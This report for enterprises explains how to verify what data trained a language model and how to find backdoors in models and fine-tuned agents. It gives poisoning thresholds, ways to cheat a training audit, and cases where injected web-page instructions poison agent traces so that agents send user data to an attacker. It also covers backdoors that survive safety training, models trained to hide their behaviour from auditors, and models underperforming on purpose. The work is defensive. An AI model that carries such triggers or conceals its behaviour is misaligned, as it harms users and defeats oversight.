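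A hash tree does the same job for a corpus. The developer hashes every document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one root hash remains. To show that a document is in the corpus, the developer provides the document and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For the 3.87 billion documents in the Olmo 3 mix, that is 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte. Publishing the root before training commits the developer to its corpus, because changing any document later would change the root.

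These checks work only if the recorded hash is genuine, and an intruder who replaces a model can also replace the hash published next to it. Banerjee, a researcher on AI integrity, points out that someone with access to the servers could swap a legitimate model for a poisoned one after installation, and recommends regularly comparing deployed models with a reference hash. An enterprise that uses a hosted model has no file to hash, so it depends on the developer to make these comparisons.

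### Signatures

A digital signature shows who issued a file. The issuer signs the manifest with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. The check fails if the manifest has changed or if someone else signed it.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one separate signature file can cover a model's parameters, configuration and datasets together. The issuer can sign with its own long-lived key, but anyone who steals that key can use it to sign malicious models. With Sigstore, an open signing project, the issuer instead logs in with an ordinary account and receives a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account. Sigstore also records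 the signing in a public log, so the account's owner can notice a signature they didn't make.

The supermarket chain first decides which issuers it trusts. It then checks the signature, recomputes the hash of each file and compares the hashes with the manifest. It also has to check who the signer is, who may not be the developer. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a catalogue that includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which customers check against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but customers still rely on NVIDIA for the copy to match what Meta released.

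NVIDIA signs models just before publication. CoSAI recommends also signing them at the end of training, because an insider could alter a model between then and publication.

Signing was very rare until recently. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reports that 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face (0.21%) had signed changes. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face didn't make its users' public keys available, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display of which signatures were valid, which doesn't count as verifying the platform under the definition above.

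Some large publishers have since started signing their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its open-weight Granite models from version 4.0 onwards, though IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing "an experimental feature". OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google and its model-sharing site Kaggle tried out, which signed models automatically at upload under the uploader's own account. The prototype suggests how hosting platforms could make signing normal without requiring anything of uploaders.

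Some signatures may never be checked. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking signatures when a server downloads a model "remains manual". The hashes on the older face datasets also went largely unchecked.

### Signed build records

A signature on a finished model doesn't verify anything about its training data unless the signed statement mentions that data. Software customers similarly can't see which source code went into a program, so software companies use build records, which list the sources and tools that produced it. SLSA's *Build*, a widely used framework, grades these records. Level 1 requires only that a record exists. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs it, and at level 3 the service is also hardened against tampering during the build. The grades reflect the principle that a record is more trustworthy when it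 wasn't written by the party with a reason to lie.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, apply the idea to models. Their attestation lists the datasets with their hashes, the training code, the software versions, the main settings and the hardware, and is tied to the hash of the finished model. A company's systems would then admit the model, block it or hold it for review. The proposal has no test results yet. Tan and colleagues say developers rarely bind such claims to the models they describe. OpenSSF's format does not yet have standard fields for training-data sources, but its designers plan to add them.

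An outsider can test a software build record by repeating the build. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, come out identical. They tried the same test with quantised models, which are compressed copies that store each parameter less precisely. Many people run these copies on their own computers, and the person who made the copy is often not the developer who signed the original.

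None of 198 popular repositories of quantised models recorded enough about the software and machine used to guarantee an identical copy. Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, and succeeded with one using only the publishers' descriptions. When they added two missing details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and a list of how precisely to store each part of the model, they reproduced seven on ordinary PC processors. Outsiders could therefore check quantisation cheaply if publishers recorded a little more.

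Repeating the training costs as much as the original run, and two runs never give exactly the same parameters because the hardware's arithmetic varies slightly.

### Re-running a sample of the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed checking samples instead. They define a proof of training data as any procedure by which a developer can convince an auditor that particular data produced a particular model. Their version starts before training, when the developer computes a number called a seed:

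*s* = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*dₙ*), *r*)

Here H is a hash function, *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the documents and *r* is a random number that the developer chooses. Any change to the corpus changes the seed, which determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. This stops a developer from training on secret data and then constructing an innocent-looking corpus that would lead to the same model.

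During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. The auditor later receives the data, code and checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and can then run two main tests.

The cheaper test relies on the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For a document *d*, the auditor calculates

average loss on text held back from training − loss on *d*,

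where the loss is the average of −log *p* that training tries to lower. This difference should jump at the checkpoint right after the model supposedly saw *d*. The auditor only has to run the model, not train it. With a 1% sample of the data, these tests cost about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

An auditor can retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and check whether the result is close to the developer's version. This takes so much compute that the auditor can test only a few segments of the training run, and it requires suitable hardware.

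Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and 8.8 billion tokens of text. They also found that the jump after training was present, and clearer, in published models of up to 1 billion parameters.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer commits to a corpus of 260 billion tokens, about as many as the largest models in the gibberish experiment used, then trains a model and saves 1,000 checkpoints at equal intervals. An auditor runs the tests that need little compute on every segment and retrains ten segments chosen at random, or 1% of the run. The table shows whether this audit would catch various kinds of cheating, based on the results and stated limits of Choi and colleagues.

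| Cheat | What the auditor finds | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Join the end of a secret run to the start of an honest one | A sudden jump in the parameters, and no trace of earlier declared text | Yes |
| Hide the jump behind invented checkpoints | No sign that the model had just trained on the declared text | Yes |
| Skip part of the declared data | Too many documents that left no trace | Yes, once retraining confirms it |
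| Add a lot of undeclared data throughout | Retrained segments end up somewhere else | Yes |
| Add a few hundred undeclared documents | Nothing that stands out from hardware noise | No |
| Edit the finished parameters very slightly | Nothing that stands out from hardware noise | No |
| Declare a corpus that already contains poison | Everything matches | No, because the claim is true |

Tests that use little compute can't find undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't have the documents to test. The auditor can find it only by retraining a segment that includes it. If the developer added text to 100 of the 1,000 segments, ten segments picked at random would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it added text to only one, the chance would be 1%. A large addition to one segment changes the parameters by an unusual amount, so the auditor can use such changes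 to choose which segments to retrain.

Retraining doesn't reveal a small addition, because the auditor has to tolerate the small differences that honest retraining also produces. In the GPT-2 experiments, retraining exposed a segment with 5% extra data from a different source. If a developer put the 250 poisoned documents from the gibberish experiment into one segment of 260 million tokens, they would make up 0.16% of it, about a thirtieth of the addition tested. If the developer spread them evenly over the run, their share would be a thousand times smaller. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

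This kind of audit can therefore give good evidence that a developer used the data it declared, but not that it used only that data, which matters more for security.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards correct results. The training data doesn't exist until the model produces it, so the developer can't commit to it in advance. Someone also has to read the training code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a cheat in which the supposed training program copies in finished parameters hidden in the "data", so retraining with it would reproduce the developer's result exactly.

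### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. For training, the developer would commit to its corpus, express every training step as equations, and produce a proof that those steps turned the declared starting point and corpus into this particular model. If the developer trained on an extra document, the equations would not hold, so a proof of the whole run would also show that the developer used no other data.

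The obstacle is the resources required. The figures below on adapters come from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), and the others come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). An adapter is a small set of parameters that a company adds to a finished model and trains without changing the model's existing parameters.

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
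| ZKAudit | Training steps | Image model, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds per step |
| Kaizen | Training steps | Image model, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Training steps for an adapter | Adapter on a language model | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on a test | Language models up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds in total at the largest size |

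The GPT-2 run in the sampling experiments took 18,000 steps. Proving that many would take about six months at Kaizen's speed, which was measured on a model with less than a tenth of GPT-2's parameters. Proving 10,000 steps of adapter training at the faster rate would take about two days, and a laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. But such a proof starts from the finished model, so it doesn't show what went into pretraining.

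zkLLMPoT reaches larger models by proving something else. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Because the model is already fixed, the developer can't tune it to the test. This is useful for checking a claimed ability, but the proof doesn't cover the training data at all, despite the "proof of training" in the paper's title. Liang and colleagues also added up separate timings for the main operations on artificial inputs, so 131 seconds isn't the time for one complete proof.

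### Hardware that vouches for a run

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. It can also attest to what it is running. When a program loads, the hardware computes the program's hash and uses a secret key from the factory to sign a report containing that hash. An outsider checks that the key's certificate leads back to the manufacturer, that the signature is valid and that the hash belongs to the expected program. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a similar process for NVIDIA's graphics chips, which developers use for training.

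A training program could hash every file it reads and the model it writes, and include those hashes in the signed report. That would link a corpus to a model without any retraining or equations. The report could also show that the program read nothing else, provided someone had inspected the program. Further training outside the sealed environment would change the model's hash, so the model would no longer match the report.

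Until recently the main trusted environments were in general-purpose processors, which are too slow for large models. *PAL\*M* (2026) notes that newer graphics chips such as NVIDIA's H100 make it possible to run heavy computations like training inside a trusted environment. Large models need many chips, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a later generation that also encrypts the links between them. For older machines, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a small trusted core that recomputes random parts of ordinary graphics chips' work. Recomputing only a sample takes less computation but brings back the uncertainty of sampling.

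Hardware attestation looks like the most realistic way to check a large training run completely, because the developer trains only once and doesn't have to prove each step mathematically. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### A valid proof of a poisoned corpus

All four claims can be true of a model with a backdoor. If the poisoned documents were already in the corpus when the developer committed to it, every hash, signature, proof and hardware report will still be valid.

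In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane of Microsoft proposed signed manifests for datasets, training software and models. Their system would reveal that an intruder had altered a dataset on its way to the developer, but only if the dataset's maker had signed a clean version first. Liu and Tsai's check on compressed models has the same limit. They point out that a faithful copy of a malicious model passes it.

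A verified corpus still helps a developer search for a backdoor, because the poisoned documents must be in it. Banerjee suggests running the whole corpus through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour, which could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. Choi and colleagues assume that running a model takes a third as much computing as training it on the same text, so one pass would take at least a third of the computing used for training. The developer would also need some idea of what bad behaviour to look for.

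### The trade-secret objection

An auditor who re-runs part of the training needs the data, the code and the checkpoints, but developers regard their corpora and training methods as valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues accept that this is a serious difficulty for their method.

Confidentiality is a weak objection to hashes and signatures, because they reveal almost nothing. However, a published list of hashes for individual documents would let anyone with a copy of a page test whether it was in the corpus, which some developers would rather avoid. They can prevent this by publishing only the root hash, a single hash computed from all the others.

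One way to audit training while keeping the developer's data confidential is to use a sealed computer cluster that both sides trust. The developer would supply the full data and checkpoints inside the cluster, and the auditor would keep only hashes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which a mutually trusted data centre re-runs parts of the training. Zero-knowledge proofs would hide the data even from the auditor, but they are too slow for pretraining a large language model. Trusted hardware can also keep data and parameters encrypted while processing them.

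The sealed cluster needs no new cryptography, but someone has to pay for it and both sides have to agree on who runs it. A developer that isn't ready for such an audit could still publish a root hash before training, which would cost very little and make a later audit possible. If the developer published the root only after training, it could choose which corpus to declare.

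## Testing a trained model for hidden behaviour

A developer can filter its corpus, publish a root hash and pass an audit of its training, and still release a model with a backdoor, because the filters may have missed the poisoned documents. Someone can also alter a model's parameters after training. An enterprise that downloads a model usually can't inspect the corpus, so it has to rely heavily on tests of the model itself.

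Ordinary tests are bad at finding backdoors. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. Trying every possible trigger isn't feasible either. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current models exceed, there are about 3 × 10²² five-token strings. Testing them all at a billion strings a second would take about a million years.

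### Backdoors that survive safety training

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to train them out. Some models repeated a hostile sentence after a trigger, and others wrote insecure code if the prompt mentioned a particular year. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

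The experiment showed only that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. When researchers later rebuilt the hostile-sentence version with Llama models, the results varied with the model and with how they had planted the backdoor. Training a model to talk like a pirate usually stopped the hostile replies, but they returned once the researchers trained it to talk normally again. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that later fine-tuning erased some backdoors and left others partly or fully working. A developer therefore can't assume that its own post-training has removed a backdoor.

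### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that checks open-weight models for hidden behaviour. The tester needs the model's files but not the trigger or any of the training data. The scanner runs the model without training it, which reduces the computation needed.

It relies on three signs. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. A trigger also changes the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of later ones. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens have very little influence on how the model processes the rest of the prompt. The third sign is that the trigger doesn't have to be exact. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors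 using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports separately that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor.

The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue 510 times under different sampling settings. Much of the output resembles the examples used in fine-tuning.
2. Find strings that recur in this output.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts, and score each piece on how much it affects the model like a trigger.
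4. Run the ten most suspicious pieces and compare the model's answers with and without them.

Leaving aside some corrections for empty or repetitive output, the score in the third step is the average over the test prompts of

*aA* + *bH* + *cL*.

*A* is the attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger. *H* is the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token. *L* is the average log-probability that the model now gives to its normal answer. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed. A low score suggests a real trigger, because a real trigger makes the output more predictable and the normal answer less likely.

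For backdoors with a fixed response, the last step uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. A clean model gives different answers, while a triggered model gives the same reply to all of them. The scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger changes the similarity of the model's answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the candidate has to more than double the rate of security flaws.

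The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (87.8%) that produced a fixed response and five of six that produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though the researchers report this check only for the fixed-response test. One clean model came close to being flagged because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

In two of the five missed fixed-response models, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings. In the other three, a fragment of the hostile sentence scored as more suspicious than the trigger.

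The 87.8% figure covers a narrow range of backdoors. The 41 models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and came from several developers, but all had the same trigger and hostile response. In the 39 that the researchers poisoned themselves, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Poisoned documents in a web crawl would make up a far smaller share of the training data, so a model might not repeat them as readily.

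Backdoors from pretraining may also work differently inside the model. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, 2026) studied backdoors, planted during pretraining, that switched a model's output to another language. They compared the ten attention components most involved in processing the trigger with the ten that normally determine the output language. Three to six components were in both groups, depending on the model's size. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the triggers they studied are processed through a somewhat separate pathway. A scanner that relies on this separation could have more trouble detecting a backdoor that shares components with the model's ordinary processing.

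The last step is also less general than the others, because the tester has to decide what kind of change in behaviour to measure. An agent that quietly adds a malicious command to otherwise varied answers might pass both of the existing checks. Bullwinkel and colleagues say other measures could be added. They also warn that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. Microsoft says the scanner is not a "silver bullet" and may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models.

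### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI, a programme on backdoor detection, in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams hadn't seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computing, but was arguably more successful.

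The programme measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned model a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In a 2024 round on language models, the top four teams all reached 1, but every trigger in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. On 12 other models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely and were close to guessing in the worst case. The drop was smaller in an earlier round on question-answering models, with a median below 0.05.

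Attackers may not need a reliable trigger. The most effective backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents worked in only about half of single attempts, which would have been too unreliable for the 2024 round.

TrojAI also found that clean models can have "natural trojans". A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. These shortcuts caused false positives throughout the programme. Detectors also tended to fit the details of a particular round and do worse on models trained with other settings.

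### Questioning the model

An auditor can also look for hidden behaviour by talking to the model, or have another model do this. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others inserted messages into text only when they appeared to be writing training data. The researchers also trained the models not to reveal these behaviours when questioned.

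Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used a helper model to write many different document openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internals did worse than that tool. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the more effective of two kinds of training against disclosure. The average success rate on these models across the tools was 22.2%.

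These rates probably overstate how well questioning would find a backdoor with a rare trigger, because ten guesses is generous and some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers. A closer comparison is a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When the auditor made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version. Like the first step of Microsoft's scanner, this technique gets the model to reproduce its training data. In the *Phantom Transfer* audits, direct questions also worked much less well on preferences tied to a trigger.

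Human auditors have had mixed success. *AuditBench* describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams identified a model's hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) write that methods from that exercise informed later audits of production models. In another 2025 exercise, testers who could only exchange text with the models couldn't tell which ones were deliberately underperforming.

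### Reading activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while processing a text. A probe is a simple classifier that takes them as input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when models with planted backdoors were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. But a probe can detect a backdoor only while it is active, so it can raise an alarm during use but won't help a tester who doesn't know the trigger. A probe's accuracy also depends on how the attacker trained the model. In TrojAI's tests, probes had an average AUC of 0.998 when the malicious response came directly after the trigger in the training examples, and 0.865 when it came at a random later point.

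Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found a way to search for hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger tend to rank highly, which gives the tester a clue to what the trigger is.

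One of the researchers' test models behaved oddly whenever a user was obsessively enthusiastic about a particular series of novels. The method scored 0.78 on this model, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the relevant prompts and a random order scores 0.18. On a copy of Hubinger's hostile-sentence model, whose trigger is a fixed string, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. These results depend on having prompts near the trigger, and the researchers made sure that the set included a few. Microsoft's scanner needs the model to have memorised poisoned examples. The researchers looked for such examples in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of them, so the two methods may suit different backdoors.

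Other methods of this kind can also fail in harder conditions. Qin, Hua and colleagues used models' internals to recover triggers that depend on meaning. This worked on toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the parameters alone for all 14 backdoors tested in two small models. But an attacker who knew about the method could train a model so that the trigger no longer ranked first among the candidates.

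### What a clean scan is worth

A scan can find a backdoor or fail to find one, but no existing scan can show that a model has none.

If the scan produces a working trigger, anyone with the model can use it to confirm that the hidden behaviour exists. The trigger doesn't prove that someone planted the behaviour maliciously, since it could be a natural trojan or a developer's fingerprint. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of such behaviour an unsolved problem, and *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that switching off internal features that reliably detect a trigger often fails to stop the behaviour. An enterprise would usually do better to replace the model than to repair it.

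If the scan finds nothing, the remaining risk depends on how likely the model was to be poisoned in the first place. Let *p* be that probability, *d* the scanner's detection rate and *f* its false positive rate. After a clean scan, the probability that the model is poisoned is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose the supermarket chain is choosing between a model from an established developer and a recipe model from an unknown uploader. The starting risks in the table are invented, and *f* is set to 0. The last column assumes the scanner works on only half of the backdoors that attackers use, which halves its detection rate.

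| Source | Risk before the scan | Risk after, if *d* = 87.8% | Risk after, if *d* = 43.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.056% |
| Unknown uploader | 20% | 3.0% | 12.3% |

At the higher detection rate, a clean scan lowers the risk from the established developer's model by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the risk from the uploader's model by 17 points. The larger drop could well change the chain's decision, but the uploader's model is still about 30 times as risky after a clean scan as the developer's model was before any scan.

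As with filters for documents, most alarms are false if poisoning is rare. If a model has a 0.1% chance of being poisoned, a scanner with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 11 clean models for every poisoned one it flagged. Microsoft's result of no false alarms in 13 clean models can't rule out a 1% rate, since even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

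### Tests that need the weights

Most of these tests require the model's parameters, also called its weights.

| Test | What the tester needs | Can a hosted model's customer run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning through chat | Ordinary access | Yes |
| Making the model continue raw text or write the user's side | Control over the exact text the model receives | Only if the service allows it |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | No |
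| Probes and activation matching | The weights, to compute activations, and for matching also a clean model | No |
| Weight analysis | The weights, and often a set of known clean and poisoned models | No |

An enterprise that uses a hosted model is therefore mostly limited to prompting it and checking its answers, which is a weak test for behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. The developer can run all of these tests, or give an outside tester access to the weights. If the developer shares the results, the enterprise needs to know which version of the model they cover, because the developer can replace a hosted model at any time.

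## What changes when a business fine-tunes a model

An enterprise that only sends prompts to a hosted model can't test it very thoroughly, but it can't damage the model either. Fine-tuning changes this. The supermarket chain could set up its recipe assistant in four ways:

1. Use a hosted model as supplied.
2. Use a hosted model that also looks things up in the chain's own documents.
3. Upload training examples to a developer's fine-tuning service. The developer runs the training and hosts the new version for the chain.
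4. Download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on machines that the chain controls.

| Form of use | Who holds the weights | Who sees the training data | Who can test | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, as supplied | Developer or its cloud host | Developer | Developer fully, enterprise by prompting | Developer. The enterprise can only stop using it |
| Hosted, with the firm's documents | Developer or its cloud host | Developer. The documents don't train the model | As above, but only the enterprise can test the model with its documents | As above. The enterprise can also remove a document |
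| Fine-tuned through a service | Developer or its cloud host | Developer sees everything, enterprise sees its own examples | Developer fully, enterprise by prompting | Either of them |
| Downloaded and fine-tuned | Enterprise | Developer sees the corpus, enterprise sees its own examples | Enterprise fully. The developer can test only the original | Enterprise. The developer can't recall copies |

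In the third arrangement, the chain's examples could plant a backdoor, but the chain can't run a backdoor scanner that needs the model's files. The developer could run one, but it doesn't know how the chain wanted the model to behave. If the assistant recommends one brand of flour, the developer may not be able to tell whether an attacker planted that behavior or the chain wanted to promote its own brand.

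In the fourth arrangement, the chain can run every available test if it has staff who know how. Nobody else is likely to test the fine-tuned version, because only the chain has it. Fine-tuning can also shift legal duties from the developer to the business.

### Three routes for malicious content

Malicious content can enter a fine-tuned model through the dataset, the environment where the training examples were recorded, or the base model the business starts from.

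The simplest attack is through the dataset. A data supplier, or a volunteer contributing to a public dataset, secretly adds examples that pair a trigger with a harmful action.

The environment route mostly concerns agents. An agent learns from traces, which record what an agent saw at each step of a task and what it did next. Paying people to produce traces is expensive, so companies often let a large "teacher" model carry out the tasks and then train a cheaper "student" model on the results. An attacker without access to the dataset can still corrupt it by hiding an instruction in a web page that the teacher visits. If the teacher obeys this prompt injection even once, the trace records the harmful action as the right thing to do on such a page, and the student learns it as a habit.

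A base model can already contain a backdoor when an enterprise starts fine-tuning it, even if the enterprise's own data is clean and the model's developer is not malicious. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data survived three further kinds of clean training, including reinforcement learning on tool use.

### Malice in Agentland

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested all three routes on two kinds of agent. One handled customer service for a simulated shop, using tools to look up and change orders. The other browsed websites to complete 165 test tasks. Most of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make the agent send the user's private data, or a description of the task, to the attacker's server. An attack counted as successful if the agent did this during a task that contained the trigger.

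Attacking the customer-service agent through its dataset took about 100 poisoned examples alongside 4,000 clean ones. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned examples, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. The web agent trained on about 45,000 recorded steps. Adding 454 poisoned steps made the attack succeed 99% of the time, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

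*Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin's summary of their work for general readers, gives a simpler figure of over 80% success from poisoning as few as 2% of the traces, but it describes an earlier version of the work. In the newer version, poisoning 2% of the customer-service data, or 80 examples, had almost no effect. The threshold is evidently sharp and varies by setting. The tool-misuse backdoors in *SilentCall* needed at least 750 examples.

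Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned customer-service examples, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a 3-billion-parameter model and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

When 5% of the web examples were poisoned, a trigger made of ordinary prose worked 98% of the time, while a random-looking string of similar length worked 8% of the time. This makes filters that search for odd strings less useful, since those triggers are harder to teach to a model. Hu and colleagues also had more success with an ordinary trigger than with a rare one.

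For the environment route, the researchers planted instructions in a tool or web page that the teacher used. This produced 200 poisoned examples out of 4,000 for customer service and 1,242 out of 54,000 for the web. The web traces also had to pass two rounds of quality checks by other models. The attack worked on the students 100% of the time in customer service and 92% of the time on the web.

The trigger in this experiment was the planted instruction itself, so one could object that this is just prompt injection. To check, the researchers gave the students the same instruction before fine-tuning, and it worked 17% and 41% of the time. Fine-tuning on the poisoned traces clearly made the students more likely to follow it. A student fine-tuned on clean traces would have been a better comparison, though, because learning to use tools may alone make a model more likely to act on whatever it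 reads. The web model could barely act as an agent before fine-tuning, when it completed only 0.6% of its tasks.

Boisvert and colleagues tested the base-model route by taking models that already had the backdoor and fine-tuning them on clean data. In customer service tasks, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after as many as 5,000 clean examples. In web tasks, the success rate stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data.

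Those base models were trained on datasets in which 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned, which may have made the backdoor unusually persistent. But an attacker who publishes a model can poison its training data as heavily as they like, because nobody else has to see the dataset. In other experiments, later fine-tuning erased some backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* also mentions 2026 research on backdoors that attackers design to survive several rounds of fine-tuning.

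In the dataset experiments, poisoned agents did about as well as agents fine-tuned on clean data, so an enterprise has no particular reason to prefer a poisoned agent, but it also can't identify one from its test scores. The summary for general readers warns that an enterprise might choose a poisoned agent because it performs better. The customer-service agent's success at its normal tasks did rise from 23% to 44% after training on the poisoned environment data, but the 23% came from a model that had received no fine-tuning.

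### How the defences did

Boisvert and colleagues tried three kinds of defence. Guardrail models, trained to recognise harmful content, screened the examples before fine-tuning. General-purpose GPT-5 models judged the finished agent's actions. A method called Watch the Weights compared the fine-tuned model with its base model, found the main directions in which the parameters had changed, and flagged tasks that activated those directions in an unusual way.

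| Defence | Web: malicious caught | Web: harmless flagged | Customer service: malicious caught | Customer service: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard, on a poisoned dataset | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, on a poisoned dataset | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |
| AprielGuard, on traces from a poisoned environment | 69.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, on traces from a poisoned environment | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |
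| GPT-5 nano, judging actions | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, judging actions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5, judging actions | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |
| Watch the Weights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Two other guardrail models caught at most 1% of the malicious examples.

A detector is only useful if it flags malicious items more often than harmless ones. Watch the Weights caught every attack on the web agent, but only because it flagged everything, including legitimate tasks. Its baseline for normal behaviour came from a sample of other data, and the legitimate tasks differed too much from that sample. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the harmless customer-service examples because they contained addresses and card numbers, which are normal in customer-service conversations.

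Three results were much better, all on the web. AprielGuard caught 69% of the poisoned web traces with no false positives, presumably because they still contained the planted instruction in plain text. Filtering would have left about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned traces. Boisvert and colleagues consider that enough for an attack, since 225 had some effect in the dataset experiment. But that experiment used a different trigger, and they didn't train a model on the filtered traces, so the filter might have been more effective than they suggest.

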